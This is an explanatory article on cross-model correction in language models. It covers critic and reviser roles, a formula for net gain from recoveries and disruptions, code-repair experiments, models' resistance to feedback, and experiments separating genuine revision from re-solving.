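# Cross-model correction: when one language model's critique improves another's output

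## What cross-model correction is and how its benefit is measured

In cross-model correction, one language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces an answer, a summary or a piece of code, and a second model criticises or rewrites it. In self-correction, a model criticises or rewrites its own output. Both normally happen while the models are in use, and neither changes what the models learned in training.

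Programmers already use cross-model correction when they have one coding agent draft a change and another review it before it is merged. Comparing scores before and after the review is a poor way to judge whether the second model was worth using. The reviewer can break correct answers as well as fix wrong ones, and the money spent on it might have paid for several more attempts by the first model. If the reviewer is the stronger model, it could have done the task itself.

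### Generator, critic and reviser

The usual way of dividing up the process comes from *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, an early survey by Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023). A language model maps an input x to an output y. A critic model takes x and y and returns feedback c. A refine model then takes x, y and c and returns a new output. *FactCorrector* (2026), a method for removing factual errors from long texts, still uses this scheme. Names for the models vary (the first is also called the actor, the policy, the solver or the upstream model), but generator, critic and reviser are the plainest.

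Suppose a user asks how long a train takes if it leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:10. The generator subtracts the hours and minutes separately, drops the minus sign from the minutes, and answers four hours and thirty minutes. The critic writes that the arrival minutes are fewer than the departure minutes, so the thirty minutes should be subtracted from the four hours, not added. The reviser receives the question, the answer and the critique, and writes three hours and thirty minutes. The reviser may be the generator, the critic or a third model. If it is not the critic, the result also depends on feedback uptake, which is how closely the reviser follows the critique.

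Some critics give much less detailed feedback than this, returning only a score or a single bit for good or bad. Pan and colleagues note that a score is easy to use for ranking or training but gives a reviser little information.

A corrector rewrites the output directly, without commenting on it. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. The reviewing model saw a programming problem and a draft solution, could not run the code, and had to return only a final program. This is convenient, but it leaves researchers with no critique to check. They can't tell from the corrected program whether the reviewer found the bug or discarded the draft and solved the problem from scratch, which is called re-solving.

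A written critique can also supply the answer instead of only identifying errors. If a critic writes "the answer is three hours thirty", the reviser need only copy it. Some experimenters guard against this. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) prompts the critic for demonstrable errors and forbids a new answer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, masked the correct final answer wherever it appeared in the feedback.

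Picking the best of several answers is different from correction, although both draw on the same compute budget. In self-consistency, the generator answers the same question many times and the most frequent answer becomes the output. In generate-and-rank, a verifier scores the candidates and keeps the top one. Pan and colleagues classify ranking as correction. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a later survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), excludes it because it doesn't refine any answer and only works if the generator produces a right answer reasonably often.

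Selecting among a generator's attempts can succeed only if at least one of them is correct. The upper limit on selection is therefore pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a generator has a 60% chance of solving each task and its attempts are independent, two attempts both fail 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so pass@2 is 84%. If it always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the others, pass@k stays at 60% however many attempts it makes. Real models fall somewhere between, and only a correction that brings in something new can help with tasks the generator never solves. Selection reaches the pass@k limit only if someone can tell which attempt is correct, which is realistic for code with a good test suite but not for an essay.

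### Who corrects whom

The critic may differ from the generator in ability, in training or in information, a difference known as supervision asymmetry.

A stronger model is the obvious choice of critic, but it is also the most open to the objection that it should have done the task itself. A small critic fine-tuned for the job (given extra training on examples of errors and corrections) takes little compute to run and leaves the harder task of generating answers to a large model. According to Kamoi and colleagues, most cross-model research up to mid-2024 used either small fine-tuned critics or debates among models of similar ability. In REFINER, one of the systems they list, a small model called T5-base was trained on 20,000 to 30,000 synthetic examples and then commented on GPT-3.5's mathematics and logic.

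There is less reason to expect an untrained critic to help when it is weaker than the generator. It might still help if recognising an error is easier than avoiding it, a hypothesis that Kamoi and colleagues trace to Saunders and colleagues (2022).

A peer model's critique might help because the peer may catch errors that the first model misses. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts. Song then compared reviews by the model that had written them, started in a fresh session, with reviews by models from other developers. Of the errors caught by either the same model or the strongest outside reviewer, only about 41% were caught by both. A lightweight outside reviewer did no better than the same model, so using a different model was not enough by itself to improve the review. Song counted the errors found but did not have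 the work revised, so the study doesn't measure how much the reviews would improve the finished work.

Even with the same two models, the result depends on which one reviews the other. Xiang and colleagues gave 116 medium and hard programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and had each review the other's drafts. Claude's review raised the pass rate of GPT-5.5's drafts from 71.6% to 89.7%, while GPT-5.5's review lowered the pass rate of Claude's drafts from 91.4% to 82.8%.

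### The feedback bottleneck

Several well-known papers had reported that models could correct their own mistakes, while several others had reported that they could not, or that trying made things worse. Kamoi and colleagues surveyed work up to May 2024 and found that much of the disagreement came from how the experiments were set up. One method, RCI, used the true answers to decide when to stop, so it never changed an answer that was already right, which hid any harm that correction might have done. Another, Self-Refine, gave the generator worked examples with wrong labels in some tasks but gave the correcting step proper instructions, so the first answers were worse than they needed to be.

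With such cases set aside, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which merely prompting a model to criticise its own answers reliably improved them on general tasks. Models revised well when they had reliable feedback from a source such as a code interpreter or a search engine. They could also learn to give feedback through fine-tuning, though many of the fine-tuned methods needed more than 100,000 training examples. But they could not produce reliable feedback on their own output from a prompt alone, except on tasks where checking an answer is clearly easier than producing one. For example, a model asked for politicians born in New York can check the names one at a time, and a model asked to reach 24 from four given numbers can check its answer by doing the arithmetic.

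This diagnosis is a large part of the case for using a second model, because if feedback is scarce, another model could supply it. A later paper, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), partly supports the idea. On naturally occurring cases, a large reviser resolved 70% of the issues without feedback and 89% with it, while a small reviser went from 26% to 53%. The small reviser gained more, but even with feedback it resolved fewer issues than the large one did without it.

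Even with good feedback, models now seem to revise less well than previously thought. Jiang and colleagues gave the feedback model, GPT-4.1 mini, the correct answer and, where one existed, the full solution, and let the generator try up to ten times. Every generator levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by taking in all the feedback. On AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best of them stayed 15 to 25% short. Another model sorted the errors that Claude 3.7 still made after ten rounds, and human annotators checked a sample. Resistance to clear and accurate feedback accounted for between 63% and 100% of these errors, depending on the task and on whether extended thinking was on. These models date from early 2025, and the size of the shortfall may well have changed, but there is still reason to measure the uptake of feedback separately from the quality of the critique.

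### What a fair comparison needs

Kamoi and colleagues separate three questions that earlier papers had conflated: whether a model can improve its own best answer using only its own abilities, whether it can do so with outside information, and whether the final output is better than what other methods would produce.

In their view, a cross-model experiment can answer only the third question. Their argument depends on what they call the best-possible initial response, a first answer produced with best effort using whatever the correcting step has access to. If the correcting step may search the web, the generator should be allowed to search too, or else the experiment measures the value of searching. Likewise, when a strong critic raises a weak generator's score, the correcting step had access to a strong model that the generator lacked when it produced the first answer, so the improvement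 is little evidence of the generator's ability to improve its own work.

The survey is not entirely consistent on this. Its checklist recommends, under the second question, testing whether fine-tuned correctors can fix the mistakes of stronger models, and elsewhere it suggests treating a small fine-tuned critic as an external tool. That exception seems reasonable for a critic too weak to have done the task itself, but it does not apply to a strong critic.

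The third question matters most to someone choosing a system, and answering it requires strong baselines. Because correction takes several model calls, Kamoi and colleagues require a comparison with strong alternatives that use a similar amount of computation. In Self-Refine, for example, one answer followed by three rounds of critique and rewriting takes seven calls, so Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, argues that the fair comparison is a vote among seven independent answers. Mirzaei ran 36 such comparisons on mathematics problems with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, matching the number of generated tokens (the word fragments in which models write). No method reliably beat the vote, and ten did reliably worse. The models were all small and worked alone or with copies of themselves, so the result shows the need for strong baselines more than it shows whether a second,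 different model helps.

Whether a multi-agent system, in which several model calls read one another's output, appears to help can depend on the baseline. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined the tables of nine studies of such systems. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a multi-agent system had beaten a single pass by one model, it showed no gain over a set of repeated samples. This proportion can't be assumed to be typical of the field, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits and most of the gains that disappeared had been within noise. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), by contrast, reports that multi-agent pipelines with well-chosen settings beat self-consistency and self-refinement at matched compute.

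Two methods can rarely be matched exactly on the resources they use, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a practical rule. Claiming a gain requires a baseline that used at least as much of the resource in question, but a baseline that used no more is enough to rule a gain out. Researchers have to name the resource in advance, because comparisons by tokens, money and waiting time can give different results. Money matters particularly when the two models have different prices.

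The baselines should also include the second model working alone. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, Claude's review improved GPT-5.5's drafts by 18.1 percentage points (pp), but the pair did no better than Claude alone. The pair solved 104 of the 116 problems at about $0.44 each, while Claude alone solved 106 at about $0.23 each.

### The net-gain formula

An overall score mixes two opposite effects. To separate them, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, run the same N tasks with and without a critic and sort the tasks into four groups.

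| | Fails with correction | Succeeds with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without correction | A | C (recoveries) |
| Succeeds without correction | B (disruptions) | D |

Without correction, A + C tasks fail and B + D succeed. Three rates follow:

- the failure rate p = (A + C)/N;
- the recovery rate r = C/(A + C), the share of failures that correction turns into successes;
- the disruption rate d = B/(B + D), the share of successes that it turns into failures.

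Correction adds C successes and removes B, so the success rate changes by (C − B)/N. Since C/N is p·r and B/N is (1 − p)·d,

change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

The change is positive when p·r > d − p·d, that is, when p(r + d) > d. So correction helps only if

p > d/(r + d).

A hypothetical critic rescues r = 30% of a generator's failures and ruins d = 10% of its successes, so its threshold failure rate is 10/(30 + 10) = 25%. A generator that fails 40 tasks in 100 recovers 12 of them and loses 6 of its 60 successes, a gain of 6 pp. A generator that fails only 20 recovers 6 and loses 8 of its 80 successes, a loss of 2 pp, because it has fewer failures to rescue and more successes to ruin.

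The threshold depends only on the ratio of d to r. A critic that rarely changes answers, with r = 3% and d = 1%, has the same threshold of 25% but a tenth of the effect. If the two rates are equal, correction helps only a generator that fails more than half the time. The gain cannot exceed p·r, even if the critic does no harm.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had already split self-correction into a "critique score", which is r, and a "confidence level", which is 1 − d. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives the same threshold for rounds of debate, stated as a success rate of r/(r + d), and shows that accuracy approaches it over repeated rounds if the two rates stay constant. With the invented critic, the threshold is 75%. A generator that starts at 60% rises to 66%, then 69.6%, and keeps approaching 75% without passing it. One that starts at 80% falls towards 75%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling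 Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) also derives an upper limit on accuracy from constant rates.

*The Calibration Floor* (2026) distinguishes the critic's contribution from the reviser's by multiplying each rate by how often the process triggers a revision, with wrong and right answers counted separately. An overall r of 30% might come from a critic that flags 60% of wrong answers and a reviser that fixes half of those, or from a critic that flags nearly everything and a reviser that fixes few. The first pair would gain a good deal from a better reviser. In the second, the critic also flags most of the right answers, which puts them at risk of being made wrong.

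Results on self-correction match the formula's prediction. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials-science questions, five models reviewing their own answers made 342 worse and 233 better. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones, so it fell most where most answers were already right. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had identified a nonexistent error.

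The formula requires outputs that are either right or wrong, so it can't count a summary that improves only a little. Also, if the runs with and without the critic are separate, some results will switch between right and wrong by chance, so there would be some recoveries and disruptions even if the critic gave no feedback. Xiang and colleagues removed this source of noise by holding the draft fixed.

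The larger difficulty is that r and d depend on the generator as well as the critic, so measuring them once does not show which generators the critic will help. A stronger generator makes different mistakes, probably harder ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that the most accurate of three models corrected the smallest share of its own errors, 17%, though it made only 30 errors in all. Vasudev and colleagues found that both rates depended mainly on the agent being corrected and less on the critic's accuracy.

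Xiang and colleagues report counts for GPT-5.5 reviewing first its own drafts and then Claude's.

| Writer of the draft | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts broken | r | d | Threshold | Failure rate p | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 64% | 7% | 10% | 28% | +12.9 pp |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 30% | 12% | 29% | 9% | −8.6 pp |

The paper's "regression rate" divides the broken drafts by all 116 tasks, so it is slightly lower than d. With the rates from the first row, the formula would predict a loss of about 1 pp for Claude's drafts. The actual loss was 8.6 pp because the reviewer fixed a smaller share of Claude's failures and broke a larger share of its successes. The 30% is a rough figure because there were only ten failures to fix, but the 13 broken drafts are hard to explain by chance.

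The rates therefore have to be measured on the pair of models and the kind of task that will actually be used. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before switching a critic on. A pilot of that size takes little work, but it can leave one of the two rates very uncertain. If the generator fails nine times in ten, a pilot of 50 tasks contains about five successes, and d is estimated from those five alone.

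## Code repair with feedback from a stronger model

Programs are convenient for studying correction because a failed test shows that a program is wrong, so no critic has to guess whether it needs revising. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) studied the explanation that comes between a failed test and a repair, a step they believed nobody had examined in detail. They had models explain their own failures, then had stronger models and finally human programmers write the explanations instead.

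### The repair loop and its baseline

Each task came with a written specification and a set of unit tests, which are inputs paired with the outputs that a correct program should produce. Repair took four steps:

1. The generator reads the specification and writes one or more programs.
2. A computer runs each program on the tests. If any program passes them all, the process ends there. Otherwise the computer returns an error message, which contains either the error that stopped the program or an input that gave the wrong output.
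3. The critic reads the specification, the program and the error message, and writes a short explanation of why the program failed.
4. The generator reads all of this and writes a repaired program, which goes through the same tests.

Suppose a program meant to find the largest number in a list starts its running maximum at zero. When tested on the list −5, −2, −9, it returns 0 instead of −2, and the error message reports only that mismatch. A good explanation adds that zero is larger than every number in an all-negative list, so the running maximum should start at the first element.

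Olausson and colleagues compared repair with drawing the same number of new programs from the generator. Ten initial programs with one repair each make twenty programs, so the fair comparison is pass@20. This count leaves out the explanations, but in an appendix they counted tokens instead and found the same trends.

By this standard, models that explained their own failures gained little. On APPS, a collection of problems from coding interviews and competitions, GPT-4's pass rate rose by at most 8% relative to fresh sampling, and GPT-3.5 gained slightly and only when it started from many first programs. GPT-4 did better with more first programs and fewer repairs of each. It reached 1.05 times the baseline pass rate with ten first programs and one repair of each, but 0.97 times with two first programs and ten repairs of each. A larger set of first programs is more likely to include one close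 enough to correct to be worth fixing.

The researchers could not predict when repair would work better than a fresh attempt. Repair succeeds more often on easy problems than on hard ones, but so does a fresh attempt.

### Replacing the critic

Olausson and colleagues suspected that poor explanations were limiting repair. To test this, they kept the same generator and changed only the model that wrote the explanations. Code Llama, Meta's open 13-billion-parameter model, received explanations from GPT-3.5 on APPS, and from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. GPT-3.5 received explanations from GPT-4 on APPS. Each failed program got one explanation and one repair attempt.

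All these pairs beat both the generator's self-repair and an equal number of fresh programs at every budget. On HumanEval, Code Llama gained more from GPT-4's explanations than from GPT-3.5's. The APPS results are more persuasive because Code Llama and GPT-3.5 had mostly matched or trailed fresh sampling there when they explained their own failures. The generator, tests and repair step were unchanged, so the improvement must have come from the explanations.

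The result doesn't show that giving feedback was the best use of the stronger model. The baseline was more programs from the weaker model, and the experiment didn't include programs written by the stronger one. The budget also didn't account for price, although a GPT-4 token cost much more than a Code Llama token.

The researchers had no model stronger than GPT-4 to critique its code, so they recruited 16 human programmers. They collected two human explanations for each of 40 failing GPT-4 programs, and GPT-4 wrote two explanations of its own for each. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs for every explanation. Repairs succeeded 52.6% of the time with human explanations, compared with 33.3% with GPT-4's own.

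| Difficulty of the problem | Repairs that pass with GPT-4's explanation | Repairs that pass with a human explanation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% | 1.5 |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% | 2.4 |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% | 4.0 |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% | 1.6 |

The human advantage grew with difficulty in relative terms, though on competition problems about 85% of the repairs still failed.

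The researchers read all 160 explanations to find out why the human ones worked better. On a cursory reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations were obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. Only two human explanations contained code or pseudocode, so the participants had not simply handed over the answer. Seven human explanations expressed uncertainty, but none of GPT-4's did, even the inaccurate ones.

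Olausson and colleagues also credit the participants with suggesting larger changes, such as treating a problem as a minimum cut instead of a shortest path. But among explanations that looked correct, 29% of the participants' proposed such a change, close to GPT-4's 27%. The explanations differed far more in accuracy, which is the more likely reason the participants' led to better repairs.

The study did not record how long the participants spent on each program, so it can't show whether their help was worth the time it took. GPT-4 is also three years old, so its error rate is weak evidence of how well current models explain bugs.

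### Tests decide what to revise

In all of these experiments, once a program passed its tests, neither the critic nor the reviser saw it again. The disruption rate d is therefore zero, at least if "right" means passing the tests. The net-gain formula, p·r − (1 − p)·d, then reduces to p·r, which cannot be negative, so a useless critic wastes money but doesn't break working programs. Fresh sampling has the same protection, because the tests also identify the successful program there. Olausson and colleagues could therefore compare the methods by how many working programs each found for the same budget.

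Olausson and colleagues assumed access to the full set of tests, including those that decided the final score, and note that real projects often have incomplete specifications and no tests for individual pieces of code. If the tests miss a fault, the program counts as finished and nobody repairs it. A repair can also pass the available tests while breaking something they don't cover. Having a model write the missing tests is only a partial remedy. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes such tests as noisy and liable to share the errors of the code that the model wrote alongside them.

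An experiment in chemistry gives an idea of what happens when feedback carries no reliable signal. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) told a model that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The model abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. At these rates, the threshold d/(r + d) is roughly 80%, so blanket criticism would help only a model that gets at least four in five answers wrong. Accuracy fell by 3 to 9 percentage points, depending on the stage of training and the wording of the message.

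When no tests are available, another model can decide which answers need revising. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning* with two small models, LLaMA-2-13B-chat and Gemma-7B-it. A verifier first judged whether an answer was correct. If it judged the answer incorrect, a refiner wrote a critique and a new answer. The refiner was the small model itself, fine-tuned on critiques it had written with access to a correct solution. For the verifier, the researchers tried a fine-tuned copy of the small model, GPT-4, and the true labels.

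On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 62.8% of LLaMA's first answers were wrong. Its own verifier selected only 19.0% of the answers for revision, while GPT-4 selected 63.3%. When the true labels determined which answers to revise, the refiner fixed 14% of the wrong ones, raising accuracy by about 9 percentage points. It did about as well with GPT-4's verdicts. So the small model could fix many more answers when a stronger verifier chose which ones to revise. Extra training data for the refiner helped only when the verifier was strong.

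GPT-4 was a less reliable verifier on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. It flagged 38.8% of LLaMA's answers although only 30.3% were wrong, so some of the flagged answers must have been correct. Accuracy rose from 69.7% to 72.4%. The paper's figures imply that using the true labels to decide which answers to revise would have raised it to about 86%. Some of that gain would come from elimination, since a random second guess among the four remaining options fixes a quarter of the wrong answers. Even a much stronger model can therefore lose most of the available gain by misjudging which answers are wrong.

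In Zhang and colleagues' system, GPT-4 only judges whether each answer is correct, and the small model writes the critique and the revision. Olausson and colleagues use tests for that judgment, so the strong model can explain the failure instead.

### Revisers that stay wrong

Even when feedback is correct, the reviser must still use it to fix the answer. Jiang and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate this step, and found that their generators levelled off below the accuracy that the feedback should have allowed. They tested five generators from the Llama and Claude families on nine kinds of task, from competition mathematics to trivia. As in code repair, only wrong answers went back for another attempt, so accuracy could never fall. The feedback came in three grades: a bare statement that the answer was wrong, an explanation the generator wrote with the correct answer in view, and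 an explanation by GPT-4.1 mini given the same information.

Better feedback helped. On AIME 2024, Llama-4-Maverick finished at 73.3% with GPT-4.1 mini's explanations, 26.7 pp higher than with bare verdicts, a difference of eight problems out of thirty. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it reached 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 pp. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and accuracy then levelled off. The shortfall on GPQA was smaller than on AIME, at 3–8% for the best generators. The worst results came from an artificial task in which the models had to use the rules of base-16 arithmetic to multiply ordinary-looking numbers. No model passed 20% after ten rounds, and imperfect feedback explains only part of this.

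On multiple-choice questions, the models often returned to the same one or two wrong options round after round. Jiang and colleagues had worried that the models might instead find the right answer by elimination.

Why the models resist is less clear. They nearly always said that they understood the feedback (over 95% of replies) and would update their view (over 96%), and then failed to do so. Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations:

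- **Familiarity.** Llama-3.3 was no more stubborn about subjects with heavily visited Wikipedia pages, which it had presumably met more often in training.
- **Length of reasoning.** Problems that needed more steps produced hardly any more resistance.
- **Particular questions.** Different models got stuck on different questions, so the difficulty does not lie in the questions alone. This is mildly encouraging for cross-model correction, because a second reviser might fix what the first cannot.
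- **Confidence.** The researchers sampled 50 answers to the same prompt and measured how far their meanings varied, a quantity called semantic entropy. Where the answers hardly varied, the recovery rate was close to zero. Where they varied a lot, it reached 40–80%.

In the first version of their paper, from June 2025, Jiang and colleagues ruled out confidence as a cause of resistance to feedback. They reversed this in the published version, reporting that confidence predicts resistance. But their confidence measure may partly capture resistance itself, because they took the 50 samples after the model had read the feedback, when a model that gives the same wrong answer 50 times is already resisting.

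Raising the temperature, which makes the output more random, helped little. A better method was to draw 25 answers each round and discard any final answer that had already failed. This reduced the shortfall but did not eliminate it, and it used far more samples per round.

The generator's own failed attempt may be part of the trouble. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave small coding models up to eight retries on 378 short Python tasks under four conditions. After a failure the model saw one of the following:

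- the original task again and nothing else;
- its failed program with a bare notice that it was incorrect;
- its failed program with the real test output;
- the same test output with an instruction to diagnose the fault before rewriting.

The bare notice serves as a placebo because it shows the model its old program without telling it anything about the fault. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 74.9% of the tasks when it started afresh and 68.8% under each of the other conditions. Test output appeared to add 12.2 percentage points compared with no retry at all, so it would have looked like a success without the fresh-start condition. At 7 billion parameters, the four conditions were statistically tied. Test output gave no measurable improvement over the bare notice at any model size.

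Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. When the models saw their failed program, 33–68% of their retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2–14% when they started afresh. The loss shrank as the models' first attempts got better, presumably because a better first attempt does less harm when a model sticks to it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found something similar in six small models that call software tools. All of them became more likely to repeat a failed call after seeing it with its error message. Most of the effect came from having the call in the transcript, regardless of the error message's content.

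Neither study had a strong critic, and a precise explanation might make the model less likely to copy its earlier code. In Verma's experiment, telling the model to diagnose first reduced copying, but it took 2.5 to 5.5 times as many tokens as starting afresh and never did significantly better. Model strength seems to matter more. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared up to five rounds of repair with five fresh samples on HumanEval, using four models from 2024 and 2025. Repair matched or beat fresh sampling for the three stronger models but did worse for the weakest, which had 8 billion parameters. It used 11–54% fewer tokens in every case. HumanEval is now an easy benchmark, so these results may not hold for harder code.

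### How newer models use feedback

In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic test with GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models. A teacher model with access to privileged information, such as the correct solution, commented on each failed attempt at hard problems in mathematics, code and logic. The teacher gave away the solution in only about 0.3% of cases. Every model improved over several turns but still left many problems unsolved. GPT-5 gained more from the feedback than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even on a mathematics set where the two started almost level, so the ability to use feedback is at least partly separate from the ability to solve a problem on the first attempt.

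The content of the criticism seems to matter more for some strong models than for weaker ones. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) retested models on causal-reasoning questions they had got wrong. When asked only "Are you sure?", GPT-3.5 and some other models corrected 89–100% of their errors, which suggests that they changed their answer whenever they were challenged. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 corrected only 25–31%. A critique that named the flaw in their reasoning, such as an overlooked common cause, raised their rates by 53–59 percentage points without stating the correct answer.

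*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison. It tested thirteen open models, of 1 to 120 billion parameters, as both students and teachers on olympiad mathematics, competitive programming, language puzzles and the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI. As in code repair, an automatic checker returned only wrong answers, and in the main experiments the teacher did not see the solution. Up to ten attempts without feedback raised accuracy by 8 to 21 percentage points, depending on the task. With the best teacher for each student, accuracy rose by 18 to 37 points.

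On each task, then, feedback from the best teacher added 10 to 17 percentage points beyond the gain from retrying alone. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because choosing the best of many teachers after seeing the results favours lucky ones. The students that retried without feedback also had their earlier attempts in context. If those attempts anchored them, as happened with Verma's models, fresh sampling would have been a stronger baseline.

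Cupiał and colleagues also found that the gain depended more on the choice of student than on the choice of teacher. A wider range of abilities among the students cannot explain this, because the same thirteen models filled both roles. Models with high first scores did not always make good use of feedback. GPT-OSS-120B started ahead of Gemma4-31B on three of the four tasks, but Gemma usually gained much more from feedback and finished ahead. Anyone pairing models therefore has reason to test the reviser as carefully as the critic.

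*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* also reports results for errors that the researchers planted. Feedback raised the share of these errors that a large reviser resolved from 86.3% to 95.6%, and the share that a small one resolved from 42.7% to 77.9%. Both did better on planted errors than on naturally occurring ones, so tests with planted errors probably overstate how much feedback will achieve in ordinary use.

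Training can also make a model better at using feedback. Klissarov and colleagues applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, to whole dialogues in which a student gets feedback until it solves the problem or runs out of turns. They first trained Gemma 3 12B on mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers improved its first attempts just as much, but only dialogue training produced a lead that grew with each further turn. Some of the benefit carried over to programming problems, where the teacher's private information was a set of unit tests. After similar training, Gemini 2.5 Flash did nearly as well as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of hard mathematics problems. The teacher needed the solution or the test results, so it did not have to be a stronger model than the student.

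## Whether the stronger model corrects the draft or solves the task again

In Olausson and colleagues' experiments on code repair, the stronger model explained the fault and the weaker model wrote the repair. In many other systems, the stronger model rewrites the draft itself. This usually raises the score a good deal, but the stronger model might have reached the same answer from the question alone. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, designed an experiment to measure how much of this gain depends on the draft.

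### Four conditions and three effects

Ning and colleagues ran every question under four conditions:

1. The generator answers the question alone.
2. The reviser receives the question and the generator's draft, looks for errors and gives its own best answer.
3. The reviser answers the question alone, with the same prompt that the generator had.
4. The reviser receives the question and the usual review instructions, but with an empty draft in place of the real one.

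The empty draft looks like an answer but has no useful content. For a multiple-choice question, it consists of two generic reasons and a letter picked without regard to the question. For a programming problem, it is a stub of valid code that does nothing. Ning and colleagues decided against using a real draft from a different question because it might contain an accidental hint.

Three differences between the scores then split up the gain:

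- re-solving effect = reviser alone − generator alone;
- scaffold effect = reviser with an empty draft − reviser alone;
- content effect = reviser with the real draft − reviser with an empty draft.

These effects add up to the whole gain from revision, because the two middle scores cancel out. The scaffold effect is what the reviser gains from the review instructions and from having text in the form of an answer to work on. The content effect is how much the draft's substance raises or lowers the score. The scaffold and content effects sum to the difference in score between revising the draft and asking the reviser directly, which is the figure that matters to someone deciding whether to pay for both models.

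The experiment used two pairs of models. In Pair 1, GPT-5-mini revised drafts by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In Pair 2, Gemini 3 Flash revised drafts by GPT-4o-mini, an older and much weaker model. The tasks were 198 science questions from GPQA, 451 harder multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and 1,054 competitive-programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The effects in the table are in percentage points.

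| Task and pair | Generator alone | Reviser, real draft | Reviser alone | Reviser, empty draft | Re-solving | Scaffold | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Pair 1 | 61.6% | 79.3% | 76.3% | 74.7% | +14.6 | −1.5 | +4.5 |
| GPQA, Pair 2 | 33.3% | 87.4% | 89.9% | 90.4% | +56.6 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| HLE, Pair 1 | 12.6% | 20.2% | 17.5% | 18.4% | +4.9 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| HLE, Pair 2 | 11.3% | 37.5% | 41.7% | 39.9% | +30.4 | −1.8 | −2.4 |
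| LiveCodeBench, Pair 1 | 50.6% | 83.9% | 61.1% | 87.0% | +10.5 | +25.9 | −3.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, Pair 2 | 28.5% | 78.1% | 43.1% | 86.0% | +14.6 | +42.9 | −7.9 |

### Multiple-choice questions

Pair 2 on GPQA is the clearest case of re-solving. GPT-4o-mini got 33.3% of the questions right, and Gemini Flash's revision raised this to 87.4%, a gain of 54 pp. But Gemini Flash scored 89.9% without seeing any draft, so the re-solving effect is 89.9 − 33.3 = 56.6 pp, slightly more than the whole gain. Giving Gemini Flash an empty draft added 0.5 pp. Replacing the empty draft with GPT-4o-mini's real one lowered accuracy by 3.0 pp, with four answers changing from wrong to right and ten from right to wrong, a difference that is not statistically significant. Asking Gemini Flash directly did at least as well as having it revise GPT-4o-mini's draft.

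The recovery and disruption rates would not have revealed this. According to the paper's counts, Gemini Flash fixed 110 of the 132 wrong drafts (r = 83%) and broke only 3 of the 66 right ones (d = 5%), but it also solved 105 of the 110 questions whose drafts it fixed without seeing a draft. The net-gain formula compares the final output with the generator's, so it can't distinguish correcting an answer from replacing it.

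None of the four content effects on multiple-choice questions is statistically significant. Revision scored about 3 percentage points higher than the reviser alone for Pair 1 and 2 to 4 points lower for Pair 2. With only a few hundred questions, the experiment could easily miss a real effect of this size. The results are good evidence that the drafts contributed little compared with the reviser's own ability, but weaker evidence that they contributed nothing.

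Re-solving can also lose right answers. On HLE, GPT-5-mini replaced 37 of Gemini Flash Lite's 57 right answers with wrong ones. It also got 34 of those 37 questions wrong in the other two conditions, so it was probably solving the questions from scratch each time rather than being misled by the draft. Some of the 57 may have been lucky guesses, since Gemini Flash Lite scored only 12.6% on the test.

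### Programming problems

On LiveCodeBench, revision beat the reviser's direct answers by 23 pp in Pair 1 and 35 pp in Pair 2. These gains are a weaker argument for using two models than they appear, because the empty stub did better than the real draft in both pairs, and both negative content effects are significant. Ning and colleagues also report the Pair 1 content effect by difficulty, which was −0.6 pp on easy problems, −3.4 pp on medium ones and −5.1 pp on hard ones.

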